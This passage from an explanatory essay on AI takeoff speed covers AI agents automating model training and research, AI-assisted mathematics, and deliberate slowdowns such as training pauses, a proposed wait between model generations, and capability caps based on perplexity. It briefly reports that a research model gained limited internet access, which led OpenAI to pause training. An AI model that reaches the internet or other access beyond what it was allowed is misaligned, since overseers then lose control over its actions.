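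GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the later stages of training for OpenAI's smaller Luna model from a fairly vague instruction. It could run a known process largely by itself, but it was poor at finding a better one.

Kirgis and colleagues (2026) found a similar division in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, part of the Princeton project CRUX. They gave agents two research questions that human researchers had already studied but not yet published. The agents did all the engineering, and the original researchers judged the papers and rejected both. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) reports that the coauthors recorded their predictions before the runs. Two papers are too few to estimate a success rate.

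These results fit the AI Futures Model's assumption that AI masters coding before research taste, but they come from models that companies had already replaced by December. In the meantime, Levent Alpöge and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, and the Lean community had certified the proof. That took good judgement about which ideas to pursue, some of it Alpöge's. But a computer can check each step of a proof with little computing power, while researchers must run compute-heavy experiments to find out whether a new training method works. AI may therefore become superhuman at mathematics some time before it is equally good at AI research.

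### Deliberate limits

Companies and governments could also choose to go more slowly. The August forecasts leave this out because they assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible.

OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn from rewards, for two weeks in August 2026, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. Pauses this short hardly change a crossing that takes years, but they would matter more in Davidson and Houlden's median case, where software doubles about every 11 days.

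On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a longer delay. According to 虎嗅网, he asked the US Congress to make companies wait 60 to 90 days after training a breakthrough model before using it to develop the next one. This would allow at most four to six generations a year. The wait would slow the feedback, as the late neutrons do in Yudkowsky's reactor example, even if each generation improved by as much as before.

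OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that companies directly limit how far AI's capability may exceed human ability, and raise the limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Such a limit needs a scale that extends beyond the human range, and they suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to manipulate. A limit based on perplexity would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much more capable without improving its predictions of text.

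凤凰网's *Google被传接近实现“递归自我改进”突破 AI行业减速呼声引发新争议* (2026) reports some critics' suspicion that leading companies want rules that smaller competitors and open-source projects can't afford to follow. Even if that is true, such a rule could still slow takeoff, provided that it covered every company able to train the most capable models.
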